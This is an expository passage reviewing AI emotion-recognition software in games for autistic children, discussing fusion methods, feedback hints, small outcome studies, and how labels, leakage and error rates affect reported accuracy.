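| Sadness | 80.2% | 86.7% |
| Anger | 70.2% | 73.9% |
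| Fear | 60.7% | 48.5% |
| Disgust | 57.1% | 37.2% |
| Surprise | 52.2% | 35.2% |
| Happiness | 47.6% | 81.3% |

People recognised happy gestures easily, while the software missed more than half of them. The software did better than people on disgust and surprise. In an expression game, a girl could jump for joy in a way any parent would understand and still fail the round. The human scores may be slightly too low because the judges could also answer "I don't know".

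When the team dropped disgust and surprise, which people often confused with fear, the software reached 77.7% accuracy and the judges 85.2%. Guessing would give 25%.

Accuracy on six emotions rose from 61.3% to 71.9% when the training set included other gestures by the same actor. The software hasn't been trained on a new player's gestures, so the lower figure is the relevant one, at least until the game has collected some examples from that child.

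The number of examples may also have mattered more than camera quality. The team repeated the test with a professional system of nine infrared cameras, which requires people to wear reflective markers. This system measures movement more precisely than a Kinect, but the researchers had only 310 gestures recorded with it, and accuracy was 54.2%.

None of this shows how well the software reads autistic children. After the actors, the project recorded adults who were not actors and non-autistic children aged 8 to 11. In *Effects of Computerized Emotional Training on Children with High Functioning Autism*, Piana, Malagoli and colleagues (2019) trained their game's recogniser on non-autistic children to identify happiness, sadness, anger and fear, then used it with ten autistic children. The autistic children's scores for expression rose over the sessions, but the recogniser awarded those scores,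 so they cannot show how accurate it was.

That check matters because some autistic children flap their hands or rock when they are excited. These movements are energetic and repetitive, and the software measures both qualities. If nobody in the training examples moves this way, the software could easily mislabel a happy child who flaps.

### Joining features or joining verdicts

Software can combine the three channels before or after classification. In early fusion, it joins the features from the face, voice and body into one list, which it gives to a single classifier. In late fusion, each channel has its own classifier, and the software combines their predictions, often by averaging the probabilities.

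The difference shows when the channels disagree. Suppose a boy smiles while he shouts, and the software has to decide whether he is happy or angry. Its training set contains 180 clips, with this invented distribution:

| Mouth | Voice | Happy clips | Angry clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Loud | 8 | 2 |
| Smiling | Quiet | 22 | 8 |
| Not smiling | Loud | 2 | 88 |
| Not smiling | Quiet | 25 | 25 |

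With late fusion, the face classifier uses only the mouth. Of the 40 clips with a smile, 30 are happy, so it gives happiness a probability of 75%. The voice classifier uses only loudness. Of the 100 loud clips, 10 are happy, so it gives happiness a probability of 10%. The software averages the two probabilities to get 42.5% and labels the boy angry.

With early fusion, a single classifier can use the combination of a smile and a loud voice. Eight of the ten clips with that combination show happiness, so the classifier gives happiness 80% and identifies the boy's emotion correctly. It has learned that loudness means something different when it comes with a smile, which a simple average of separate predictions cannot capture.

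However, early fusion's result depends on only ten clips, and if raters had mislabelled four of them, it could have been reversed. In practice, many combinations are rare, and data on autistic children are already scarce. Late fusion needs fewer examples because each classifier can learn from all the clips in its own channel. Developers can also adjust the weights. In this example, late fusion's result changes to "happy" when the face's weight exceeds about 62%. Developers have to choose that weight using one set of children and test it on others, because otherwise it will fit only the first set.

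Late fusion also handles missing data more easily. When the boy turns his head, the software can drop the face and use the voice result alone. A classifier built for one joined list needs an extra method to fill in the missing face features.

The choice of fusion method sometimes depends on the data available. *Multimodal Approach Based on Autistic Child Behavior Analysis for Meltdown Crisis Detection* describes a neural network that detects meltdowns (episodes of intense distress) using early fusion of emotional and physical-activity data. Its developers judged late fusion and a hybrid of the two methods impractical because their emotion and activity datasets were so different.

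An expression game may not need fusion. In the ASC-Inclusion race, the child has to express an emotion through one specified channel each turn. If a girl looks happy but sounds flat, a combined result of "happy" would hide that she could practise expressing happiness with her voice. Fusion makes more sense for estimating how a child is doing overall, for instance during a therapy session.

### Shouting first, face second

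Li, Bhat and Barmaki (2021) built a system for that purpose, described in *A Two-stage Multi-modal Affect Analysis Framework for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*. They used recordings of six autistic children singing, dancing, drumming, doing yoga or playing with robots in play therapy. Human coders had labelled the clips, and the team grouped the labels into positive, neutral and negative.

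The system checks the voice first and does not average the three signals. It starts with the voice because the researchers had noticed that children who took part unwillingly tended to shout and scream. Software cuts the sound into three-second pieces and turns each into a spectrogram, an image that plots frequency against time and shows energy as brightness. A neural network then classifies each one as negative or not.

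If the voice is not negative, the system analyzes the face. It takes every fifth frame, finds the faces and discards those that do not match its stored pictures of the children, so that a therapist's smile does not affect the result. A second network labels each remaining face as positive or neutral, and the clip gets the more common label.

| True label | Clips | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
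| Neutral | 384 | 285 (74%) |
| Positive | 68 | 43 (63%) |
| Negative | 19 | 13 (68%) |

Overall, the system labelled 341 of 471 clips correctly, or 72.4%. A program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 81.5%, but it would never have identified a happy or unhappy child. On UAR, which is a fairer comparison, the system scored about 69% and the constant answer would have scored 33%.

The voice stage was 94.5% accurate, but negative clips were so rare that even a small rate of false alarms produced more false alarms than correct detections. Based on the rates that Li and colleagues report, the system marked about 33 clips as negative, of which only 13 were negative and the other 20 were neutral. A therapist who checked every warning would find that about three in five were false. The face stage cannot correct these errors because clips marked negative never reach it.

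Li and colleagues do not report how well the face or the voice alone would have sorted the clips into all three groups, so their test does not show whether combining them helped. They also chose the order of the stages after studying the same recordings. Screaming may be a better sign of distress in these six children than in a child who goes silent when upset.

### m_AutNet

*m_AutNet* (Kurian and Tripathi, 2025) describes a system of the same name, designed for autistic children, that recognises emotions from the face and voice together. Its reported accuracy of 88.25% is the highest among these systems. According to Sohn, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of generative AI for the assessment and treatment of autism*, the test used videos of 75 children with behaviours such as spinning and head-banging.

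One network turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers. During training, it moves the lists for the same emotion closer together and the lists for different emotions further apart. Another network extracts features from autistic children's speech. Features from pictures and sounds normally have quite different ranges and patterns, so two more networks make them more alike. One measures how far apart the two sets still are, and the other changes the features to reduce that distance.

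The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement that would turn one set into the other. If the face features were at 0 and 1 and the voice features at 2 and 3, each face feature would have to move by 2 to match the voice features, so the distance would be 2. Once the two sets overlap well, a single classifier can work with both. This is closer to early fusion than to late fusion, because the software combines the channels before it classifies the emotion.

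m_AutNet has the advantage of being trained on data from autistic children, unlike the voice and body recognisers in ASC-Inclusion. Kurian and Tripathi report that it outperformed earlier recognisers for autistic children. That comparison does not show how much the voice contributed, because a better face network could have produced the whole improvement. Measuring the voice's contribution would require running the face part, the voice part and the combined system on the same clips.

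The system is also personalised, so its accuracy depends partly on whether the software was trained on data from the children in the test. In the Genoa experiment with actors, training on the people being tested raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. The 88.25% here cannot be ranked against the play-therapy system's 72.4%, because the emotions, children and recordings all differ.

### General-purpose models

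Developers can now also give a video to a general-purpose AI model and ask it what is happening, without training a recogniser first. Sohn and colleagues describe one test of this approach on 216 home videos, each 5 to 15 minutes long, of 83 autistic children whose average age was just under ten. The task was to recognise styles of interaction between parent and child, using a coding scheme called the Family Observation Schedule, so the results apply to emotions only indirectly.

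AV-FOS, a specialised model that uses both pictures and sound, reached 85.9% accuracy. It outperformed GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that accepts pictures and text but not sound. GPT-4V is several generations old, so its result is a poor guide to what current models can do. There seems to be no published test of a current general-purpose model on emotions in videos of autistic children.

AV-FOS also beat two networks that used only the picture. Its accuracy was 3.0 percentage points higher than the better network's, and its F1 score, which takes into account both missed cases and false alarms, was about 0.05 higher, at 0.59 out of 1. This is the closest thing to evidence that adding sound to pictures helps with autistic children, but the models also differed in design, so sound may not account for all of the improvement. The low F1 score despite high accuracy suggests that AV-FOS, too, had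 trouble with the less common categories.

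## How a game turns a reading into feedback, and what small studies found

A recogniser returns a label, such as "sad", and a number for how certain it is. A child can't tell from these what to do differently, so the game has to turn them into feedback. The ASC-Inclusion games can move a piece, prompt another attempt or give a hint, but listeners judged only 65% of the voice hints correct. In small studies of expression games, autistic children's scores rose within days or weeks. Software awarded most of those scores, so the children may have become better at making expressions that the software scores highly without becoming easier for people to understand. FaceMaze, a maze game from Canada, has the best evidence because people judged the children's faces.

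### One turn of the expression game

Suppose a girl playing the ASC-Inclusion race has to look surprised on her turn. The webcam films her, and the recogniser returns the most likely emotion with a confidence score. If the emotion is surprise and the score is high enough, her robot moves forward one square. If the score is high but the emotion is something else, such as fear, the robot stays where it is. If the score is low, the game shows no verdict and prompts her to try again.

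The recognition software gives no verdict when its certainty is below a level called the confidence threshold. Marchi and colleagues added this rule because the software sometimes fails to recognise an emotion that the child has expressed correctly. The first player to reach the end wins, so a child can lose the race because of a wrong rejection.

The threshold helps only when the software's confidence is low. A recogniser that has learned to classify every open mouth as surprise can be wrong with high confidence. A higher threshold would prevent more wrong rejections, but children would have to repeat expressions more often. A child who has to look surprised four times in a row may well conclude that she is doing it badly, even if the game never tells her that.

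Piana and colleagues developed a body-movement game, *Guess the Emotion*, from the same project. If the software doesn't detect the right emotion, the game apologises for not recognising it and encourages the child to try again, up to three attempts in all. It never tells the child that an expression was wrong, which is kinder and, when the software is at fault, more accurate. But a child who did make a mistake doesn't learn what it was.

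### How the software finds a hint

Marchi and colleagues wanted the game to show children what to change. The voice recogniser alone uses thousands of measurements, too many to show a child, so the team chose a short list of qualities that a child can control, such as pitch and loudness for the voice, energy and smoothness for body movement, and action units for the face.

To choose a hint, the software gradually changes the numbers that describe the child's failed attempt until the classifier labels it as the target emotion. The difference between the original and altered versions shows what the child should change.

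In an invented example, a girl tries to sound happy, and the game measures her pitch, pitch variation and loudness in standard deviations from her own average. The classifier adds twice her pitch, twice her pitch variation and her loudness, then labels a positive total "happy" and a negative one "sad". Because pitch and pitch variation count double, the software changes them by 0.2 at each step and loudness by only 0.1.

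| | Pitch | Pitch variation | Loudness | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her attempt | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.5 | Sad |
| After step 1 | −0.3 | −0.8 | +0.6 | −1.6 | Sad |
| After step 2 | −0.1 | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.7 | Sad |
| After step 3 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.2 | Happy |

Her pitch and pitch variation each had to rise by 0.6, and her loudness by 0.3, so the game can tell her to raise her pitch and vary it more. In ASC-Inclusion, up or down arrows show the direction of the change. For the face, the game shows which movement is missing or out of place. If a smile is missing, for example, arrows on a picture of a face point outwards from the corners of the mouth.

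The example also shows how a hint can mislead. The girl was already speaking more loudly than usual, but the hint is still to speak louder, because more volume always raises the score under this rule. The method finds a change that would produce the desired classifier result, but a parent listening to her might suggest something else.

### How good the hints are

Marchi and colleagues tested the voice hints on recordings of non-autistic children, using only two emotions, happy and sad. People who listened to the recordings judged 65% of the hints correct on average. The figure was 70% for pitch and pitch variation, and lower for loudness and speech rate.

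That is a weak result. Each hint is only "more" or "less", so if one of the two is always right, random guessing would be correct half the time. Happy and sad voices are also fairly easy to tell apart, because they usually differ in arousal, which the voice software detects best. A hint that helps a child sound proud instead of happy would probably be harder to get right. The listeners only judged the advice, so the test does not show whether a child could follow it or would sound happier afterwards.

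The examples behind the hints also have limits. The team surveyed 40 non-autistic adults in Poland to find out which features people associate with each of 18 emotions. An experienced actor then recorded each emotion correctly, and again with one feature missing. The researchers kept 152 recordings, fewer than three for each combination of emotion and channel. The actor's deliberate mistakes each left out only one feature, but a child's failed attempt may lack several at once or include a movement not on the list.

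Games without a recogniser can give reliable hints because their correct answers are set in advance. *MiEmo*, by Chitti, Actis-Grosso and colleagues, describes a game in which the child taps or drags pictures on a tablet. In one task, the child builds a face showing a particular emotion, such as fear, from a choice of eyes and mouths. After a mistake, the game highlights either the correct eyes or the correct mouth in green and prompts the child to try again. After three failed attempts, it shows the solution.

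Nineteen autistic children tried MiEmo once, for up to 20 minutes, with a therapist beside them. The therapists rated its usability at an average of 87 out of 100 for one group of children and 97 for the other, but the study did not test whether the children learned anything. It did show that feedback can upset a child even when it is correct. MiEmo reinforces each emotion with music and colour, and one boy was anxious before the game started because he did not want to see the blue of sadness or the angry face. Chitti and colleagues left his data out of the main analysis.

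### What families thought of the games

Eighteen families tried prototypes of the ASC-Inclusion games and rated the expression game 3.06 out of 5 and the voice game 4.04. The voice game plays an example before the child speaks, then shows the emotion it detected and uses gauge bars to compare the child's voice with a recorded model. A child who fails can see which bar was far off, whereas in the expression game, which is a race, the main result of a failed turn is that the robot doesn't move. This difference in feedback may explain the ratings, although the families could equally have preferred the voice game because it was more fun or made fewer mistakes.

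Sixteen families rated the whole programme 8.14 out of 10 on average. All the families who completed it noticed positive changes in their child, though two parents weren't sure that the game had caused them. These opinions cover the lessons, stories and rewards as well as the recogniser, and they don't include families who gave up early.

### Guess the Emotion

The controlled trials of EmotiPlay measured how well children recognised emotions but, as Marchi and colleagues acknowledge, did not test how well they expressed them. The evidence on expression comes from much smaller studies.

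Piana and colleagues trained nine autistic boys and one autistic girl, with an average age of 9.6, on *Guess the Emotion*. Each child played ten sessions of up to 20 minutes over four to six weeks. In each of a session's 12 rounds, the child watched the silhouette of another child acting out happiness, sadness, anger or fear, and chose the emotion from a list. The child then tried to express the same emotion with their own body, and the recogniser checked the attempt.

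Scores rose on both tasks. Children's recognition of the silhouettes improved mostly in the first six sessions and then levelled off, while their expression scores rose more gradually. Kowallik and Schweinberger give the average gains as 21% for expression and 28% for recognition. These figures probably describe the rise over the whole training. Piana and colleagues define the gain as the average change from one session to the next, but nine steps of 28 percentage points would add up to 252.

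The children's expression scores may have risen because they learned to show emotions more clearly, or because they learned to face the camera, exaggerate, or repeat whatever gesture last earned a point. Only clearer expression would help a classmate understand them.

The software accepted 74% of the children's expressions of happiness, 63% of sadness and 45% of anger, but only 8% of fear. Piana and colleagues suggest that autistic children's difficulties with imitation may be responsible, but the software is at least as likely to be the problem. It was trained on non-autistic children, and none of the ten autistic children scored above 20% for fear, although they correctly identified it in 76% of the silhouettes. Asking a few adults to name the emotions in the recordings would have helped to show which explanation is right.

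The children also took the Test of Emotion Comprehension, outside the game, before and after training. Their average percentile, compared with children in general, rose from 27 to 48. Piana and colleagues regard the test as a measure of recognising facial expressions, so they interpret the gain as transfer from bodies to faces. Kowallik and Schweinberger describe it as a broader test of emotional understanding. It does not measure how well children express emotions.

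Even this gain is open to doubt. Seven of the ten children improved, two stayed the same and one got worse. One child went from the 1st percentile to the 82nd, and without that child the average gain falls from 21.5 points to about 15. Five autistic children who did not play the game took the test twice, about two months apart, and gained an average of 9.6 points, which was not significantly different from the gain in the group that played. The untrained children started much higher, at an average of 47, so they had less room to improve.

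Piana and colleagues cite correlations between game scores and test gains as evidence of transfer, but the published figures conflict. Marchi and colleagues report a correlation of +0.68 between recognition scores in the first six sessions and the gain in percentile, while Piana and colleagues report −0.27, apparently for the same ten children. Both papers report a correlation of 0.64 for expression over the whole training, but only Piana and colleagues call it significant. With so few children and such inconsistent results, these correlations are not good evidence of transfer.

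### Robot against video

Lecciso, Levante and colleagues (2021), in *Emotional Expression in Children With ASD*, compared two ways of showing children what to copy. They paired 12 autistic boys aged 6 to 13 by age and IQ. One boy in each pair copied the expressions of Zeno, a small humanoid robot, and the other copied a non-autistic child on video. Over four days, each boy had to imitate 320 expressions. Software analysed his face, and the robot or the child in the video said "Very well" if he got it right. If he didn't, the training continued.

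A therapist tested the boys before the training and again nine or ten days later, asking them to show each of four emotions five times with no model to copy. The software scored each attempt as correct or incorrect. The average scores, out of 5, were as follows.

| Emotion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Sadness | 1.50 | 3.42 |
| Fear | 0.92 | 3.00 |
| Anger | 1.83 | 4.08 |

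Lecciso and colleagues report that the total rose from 8.75 to 14.75 out of 20, although the four averages before training add up to only 7.5. From either starting point, the rise is large for four days of training. The test's strengths are that the boys had to produce the expressions for a person, without the robot or the video in front of them, and that they could still do so more than a week later.

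The main weakness is the scoring. The boys practised by imitating video clips that the team had chosen because its software scored them highest. They received praise when the software scored their own attempts well, and software also marked the test that followed. They may have learned expressions that anyone would recognise, but the study cannot show whether they did.

This study had no untrained group either, and all the boys were receiving behavioural therapy at the same time. Results with the robot and the video did not differ significantly, but with six boys in each group, the study could have detected only a very large difference. If the two are equally effective, a video would be the far cheaper choice.

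Before training, the boys averaged 19.3 out of 20 when asked to point to the photograph showing the right emotion, and all 12 scored 20 afterward. They had little difficulty recognizing basic emotions in photographs to begin with, which fits Kasari's doubts about teaching this skill.

### FECTS and EmoLand

*FECTS* (Wan, Deng and colleagues, 2022) describes a Chinese program in which children match photographs and drawings of faces, work out how someone in a story would feel, and then imitate moving pictures of expressions. During the imitation exercise, the screen shows the child's face, as a mirror would. A recogniser displays its result after each attempt, and a therapist praises good ones. If a child's expression improves, the mirror or the therapist could be responsible just as easily as the recogniser.

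Ten autistic children aged 3 to 8 used the program for about 20 minutes a day on four days, with no comparison group. The four children under five often got stuck, repeating the same action or leaving the program by tapping at random, and Wan and colleagues could not use their data. Only 540 of the 864 training records and 71 of the 133 videos were valid. The study is useful mainly as a warning that a game for eight-year-olds may not work for four-year-olds.

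EmoLand (Min Fan and colleagues, 2025) is a newer web game for young children. It presents emotions in short animated stories, and children first match expressions, then copy them, then make them without a model. Twelve autistic children aged 4 to 7 played it for three to seven half-hour sessions. Their average score for recognising expressions on cards rose from 2.19 to 3.07, and the share of available stars they earned for making expressions rose from 15% to 60%. *Artificial intelligence-supported therapeutic interventions for autism spectrum disorder* (Kuca, Stencel and colleagues, 2026) includes EmoLand in its review of 14 studies.

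The star rate quadrupled, but the study had no control group. If the game's own recogniser awarded the stars, as seems likely, the result has the same weakness as the expression scores in *Guess the Emotion*. The cards are a better measure because they do not depend on a recogniser, though children of this age can also improve by taking the same kind of test twice.

Kuca and colleagues conclude that games showed the most consistent success in teaching emotions, citing *Guess the Emotion*, EmoLand and a trial of therapy with a robot. Neither game had a comparison strong enough to support that conclusion. They also note that many of the 14 studies they reviewed had no control group and that most had fewer than 20 participants. Without a control group, improvements with other causes can be mistaken for effects of the game, which may partly explain why the success looks consistent.

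### FaceMaze and human judges

FaceMaze is the only game in this group for which researchers asked people to judge the children's expressions. According to its developers' description, the University of Victoria's *Face Maze*, the child steers a Pac-Man character through a maze and collects fruit. To score points, the child must pose facial expressions for a webcam, and software evaluates them. In the version researchers tested, children made happy or angry faces to get past obstacles.

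*Training Facial Expression Production in Children on the Autism Spectrum* (2014) reports a test in which autistic children and non-autistic children with similar IQs posed expressions before and after playing the game. Raters who knew nothing about the study then judged the quality of the poses. Kowallik and Schweinberger report that the autistic group had 17 children, aged 6 to 18. Their happy and angry faces were rated higher after the game, but their surprised faces, which they had not practised, did not improve.

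The raters had no connection to the software, so a grimace that only the software would accept would not have earned a good rating from them. If the children had merely become more relaxed in front of the camera or more willing to cooperate, their surprised faces should have improved too, but they did not. Practising two expressions also did not help with a third, so a game would probably have to teach each expression separately.

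The Transmitter's *Pac-Man maze leads children with autism to ‘good’ smiles* reports that the autistic children's smiles caught up with those of the non-autistic group, and that their angry faces were rated better than the other group's. Both groups had played the game, so this comparison does not show how autistic children would have done without it.

The study does not show whether the recogniser was necessary, because every child who practised happy and angry faces received feedback from it. Practising them in front of a mirror or with a parent might have worked just as well. To find out, researchers would need a group that practised the same expressions for the same time without the recogniser's feedback.

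According to The Transmitter, the researchers also didn't check whether the improvement lasted or carried over into daily life. It is unclear whether the children's spontaneous smiles changed, which is a serious gap because autistic people differ most from others in their spontaneous expressions.

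## How accuracy is measured and what errors do to a lesson

In the FaceMaze study, people with no connection to the software judged how good a child's angry face was. Every test of a recogniser needs a judgement like that, because the software's answers have to be checked against another source. An accuracy figure depends on who supplied the correct answers, how many examples of each emotion the test contained, and whether the software was trained on data from the same children. Even a recogniser with a respectable score can give a child a lot of wrong feedback. If it accepts 80% of right attempts and 30% of wrong ones, a child who is right 60% of the time gets wrong feedback on about one turn in four.

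### Where reference labels come from

The easiest way to label a recording is by the emotion the person was told to express. If a researcher asks an actor to look angry, the recording counts as anger whether or not the actor managed it. When the Genoa team showed its actors' movements to other people, those viewers named the intended emotion only 62% of the time. Such labels are even less reliable for children in an expression game, which exists because some of them try to look angry and don't succeed.

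Raters instead watch a recording and say what they see. This suits an expression game, which is supposed to teach children to make expressions that other people can read. But raters' labels don't always all get used. Li and colleagues worked with play-therapy recordings that coders had sorted into eight categories, including "odd positive". They left out the "odd positive" clips and merged three other categories into "positive". Their accuracy figure therefore doesn't cover happy behaviour that looked odd to the coders, which a recogniser for autistic children needs to handle.

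A third option is to ask the child. Only the child can report the feeling firsthand, but this requires finding the right word for it, which is part of what these games teach. A therapist who knows the child can use context that a stranger lacks, such as that a particular boy flaps his hands when he is pleased. However, another person would find it hard to reproduce her judgement, and she may be biased by hoping to see progress.

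Bakker, McClenahan and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Selecting Reference Measures for the Analytical Validation*, rank the measures developers can use to check a health sensor. Objective recordings come first, then observation by a trained professional, then reports from patients or parents. Emotion has no agreed objective measure, so the best available choice for expressions is probably to have several trained observers score the same video. Keeping the video lets others score it again later. Bakker and colleagues also argue that cost and convenience rarely justify using a lower-ranked measure.

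Some developers label their training data without human annotators. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took their labels from two existing recognisers, and recommend this as a "scalable, clinically-aligned alternative to manual annotation" where resources are short. In *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020) warn developers against a similar shortcut, checking a new device against the previous model, because each generation then adds its own errors to those it inherits. Having people correct a machine's guesses may not solve the problem either. In *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation* (2025), unreliable predictions frustrated the annotators and made their answers more variable.

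### How far raters agree

Disagreement between raters limits what an accuracy score can mean. Suppose one rater labels a set of clips, and a second, equally careful rater agrees with 80% of the labels. A recogniser that reads children as well as the second rater does will also score about 80% against the first rater's labels. If another recogniser scores 95%, it has probably learned the first rater's labelling habits, which won't help a child whose classmates interpret emotions differently.

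Researchers can get more consistent labels by using the majority judgement of several raters. They can also drop the clips on which raters disagree, as Kalantarian and colleagues did in their test of commercial recognisers. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but the test contains only expressions that people find easy to identify.

The percentage of agreement can also make raters look better than they are. In this invented example, two raters sort 100 clips into neutral and emotional:

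| | Rater B: neutral | Rater B: emotional |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: neutral** | 70 | 10 |
| **Rater A: emotional** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 clips, but both of them call most clips neutral, so they would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each rater chooses "neutral" 80% of the time. If they chose at random at that rate, both would say "neutral" on 64% of clips (0.8 × 0.8) and "emotional" on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If each rater had called half the clips neutral, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

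The low value reflects real disagreement between the two raters. At least one of them saw emotion in 30 of the clips, but they agreed on only ten of those. A recogniser trained on either rater's labels would have little reliable information about what an emotional clip looks like.

### Accuracy, recall, precision and UAR

Accuracy is the share of all examples that the recogniser labels correctly. Recall looks at one emotion at a time: of the clips that really are happy, how many does the software label happy? Precision starts from the software's answer: of the clips it labels happy, how many really are? (In both cases, "really" means according to the reference labels.)

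UAR, the score that Marchi and colleagues used for voices, averages the recalls over all K emotions:

UAR = (1/K) × (recall₁ + recall₂ + … + recall_K)

Suppose a test has 100 clips, and most of them are neutral, as they often are in recordings of ordinary play. An invented recogniser labels them as follows:

| True emotion | Labelled neutral | Labelled happy | Labelled sad | Labelled angry | Recall |
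|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (80 clips) | 56 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 70% |
| Happy (10) | 2 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 70% |
| Sad (5) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 60% |
| Angry (5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 60% |
| **Precision** | 92% | 47% | 21% | 30% | |

The program gets 69 of the 100 clips right, so its accuracy is 69%. Its UAR is (70 + 70 + 60 + 60) / 4, or 65%. A program that labels every clip "neutral" would have a higher accuracy, 80%, but a UAR of only 25%, the same as random guessing among four answers.

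UAR also has weaknesses. This test has only five angry clips, so a different answer on one of them changes the recall for anger by 20 points and the UAR by 5. UAR also ignores precision, which matters a great deal for glasses that name other people's emotions. If this recogniser ran on the glasses, they would display "sad" 14 times and be right three times. Ten of the 11 errors would be neutral faces. A child who trusted the glasses would learn to mistake neutral faces for sad ones, such as his mother's face when she is listening.

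Banos and colleagues found that 37 of the 65 studies in their review reported accuracy, while only four reported UAR. They recommend the F-score, which combines precision and recall. A table like the one above is more useful than any single measure, because a developer can use it to calculate all of these measures and to see which emotions the software confuses.

### Testing on children the software has never seen

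A ten-minute video of a boy at play contains thousands of frames, many of them almost identical. If a researcher shuffles the frames, trains a recogniser on 80% of them and tests it on the rest, nearly every test frame will closely resemble one in the training data. If the boy was happy for most of the video, the software can score well by recognising him, or even his red jumper, and labelling the frame "happy". That won't help it recognise another child's emotions. Splitting the frames this way is a form of leakage, meaning that information from the test data gets into the training.

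In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) tested activity-recognition software on recordings from phones that 30 people carried while walking, sitting, climbing stairs and so on. When they split the recordings at random between training and testing, the software misidentified about 2% of the activities, even with data from only two people. When they tested it on people it hadn't been trained on, the error was 27% after training on one person and about 7% after training on 29. Random splitting had understated the error and hidden the benefit of recruiting more people. Saeb and colleagues also reviewed studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors, and found that almost half had split their data at random.

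The effect can be much larger for emotions. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, rebuilt seven published systems for recognising emotion in adult voices and tested each on both familiar and new speakers. Accuracy was between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points lower with new speakers. The largest drop, from 88% to 25%, was on a collection with only four speakers, where guessing would be right 14% of the time. On a larger collection of 107 speakers, one system's accuracy still fell from 80% to 50%.

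Recognising the speaker probably explains only part of the drop. Several of the original studies had made altered copies of their recordings, for example at a different pitch, before splitting the data, so copies of the same recording could end up in both the training and test data. Baah-Mensah and Owusu corrected this when they separated the speakers, so their figures don't separate the effects of the two errors.

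In their audit, one system scored 84.3% when its developers rescaled each speaker's voice using that speaker's own recordings, including those in the test, and 75.7% without this step. Marchi and colleagues rescaled the children's voices in a similar way, so their published scores probably overstate how accurate their system would be in a new child's first sessions.

Testing emotion recognition software on new people may not be enough if the test material is the same as in training. Many studies of brain recordings show everyone the same videos and label each recording with the emotion the video is meant to cause. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, found that software trained on such recordings could partly identify which video a person was watching. Its accuracy fell by 2 to 44 points when both the people and the videos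 were new. A voice game could similarly recognize the sentence instead of the emotion if every child in the training data said one sentence for "angry" and another for "sad".

Leakage is widespread. A survey by Kapoor and Narayanan found it in at least 294 papers from 17 disciplines, as cited in *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026). In research on very brief, subtle facial expressions, *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (Varanka, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that some models did no better than random guessing once the leaks were fixed.

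The right test depends on how people will use the product. Saeb and colleagues explain that software meant for new people or new clinics needs to be tested on them. By the same reasoning, a game for sale across Europe needs tests on unfamiliar children, in each language, on the cheap tablets and laptops that families own. A recogniser that adapts to one child is an exception, because its developers can fairly train it on the child's earlier sessions and test it on later ones. Collecting more frames is no substitute for including more children. *Machine learning and deep learning applied to EEG and fNIRS*, a review of software for diagnosing autism from brain recordings, points out that cutting recordings into more pieces adds samples without adding variety among people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues collected tens of thousands of frames, but from only 15 children.

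Few studies in this field demonstrably meet the standard. In Banos and colleagues' table of methods, about half of the 65 studies have no adequately described validation method, and only one is explicitly listed as holding out all of a person's data for testing. The true number is higher. Marchi and colleagues also left out one child at a time, and Li and colleagues seem to have split their recordings by child, but the table describes their methods only in general terms. Some of the 65 studies tested how well people recognise emotions, so this kind of validation did not apply to them. Even so, a reader usually can't tell whether a score would hold for a new child. Eighteen of the studies reported accuracy above 90%, but Banos and colleagues note that most of these did not describe their evaluation in enough detail.

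### What errors do to a lesson

Suppose a recogniser has passed a fair test on new children, and it accepts 80% of right attempts and 30% of wrong ones. A girl makes 100 attempts at an angry face, and 60 of them are right:

| | Praise | "Try again" |
|---|---|---|
| 60 right attempts | 48 | 12 |
| 40 wrong attempts | 12 | 28 |

The game gets 24 of its 100 verdicts wrong. It praises her 60 times, but in 12 of those cases (20%) she had made the wrong expression. It tells her to try again 40 times, but in 12 of those cases (30%) her expression was correct. The game's own score would not show these errors, because it accepts 60 attempts and she got 60 right, so the two kinds of error cancel out and the total looks perfect.

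The same software treats other children quite differently:

| Child is right on | Wrong verdicts | Praise given to wrong attempts | "Try again" given to right attempts | Attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of attempts | 28% | 60% | 7% | 40% |
| 60% | 24% | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| 90% | 21% | 4% | 72% | 75% |

Most of the praise that the child who most needs help receives is for wrong expressions. The child who has nearly mastered the skill gets little false praise, but most of the game's prompts to try again are wrong in her case. She might reasonably conclude that the game is broken, or change an expression that was already fine.

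The last column shows that game scores understate progress. With these error rates, a real improvement of 10 percentage points raises the share of accepted attempts by only 5 points. The scores are also too high for weak players and too low for strong ones.

How much this harms learning probably depends on whether the errors are random. If they are, a correct attempt still earns praise far more often than a wrong one, 80% of the time against 30%, so a patient child could work out what to do. Consistent errors are worse. If the software rejects a boy's correct angry face every time because his mouth is open, each attempt gives him another reason to stop making that face. An average acceptance rate of 80% could mean that the recogniser works fairly well for every child, or that it works perfectly for four children and never for a fifth. Developers should therefore report results for each child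 as well as the average.

### Letting the software give no verdict

A confidence threshold raises accuracy but lowers coverage, the share of attempts that get a verdict. Suppose the software gives 50 confident verdicts, of which 45 are right, and 50 doubtful ones, of which 30 are right. If the game uses all of them, its accuracy is 75%. If it uses only the confident ones, accuracy rises to 90%, but the child gets no answer on half of the turns.

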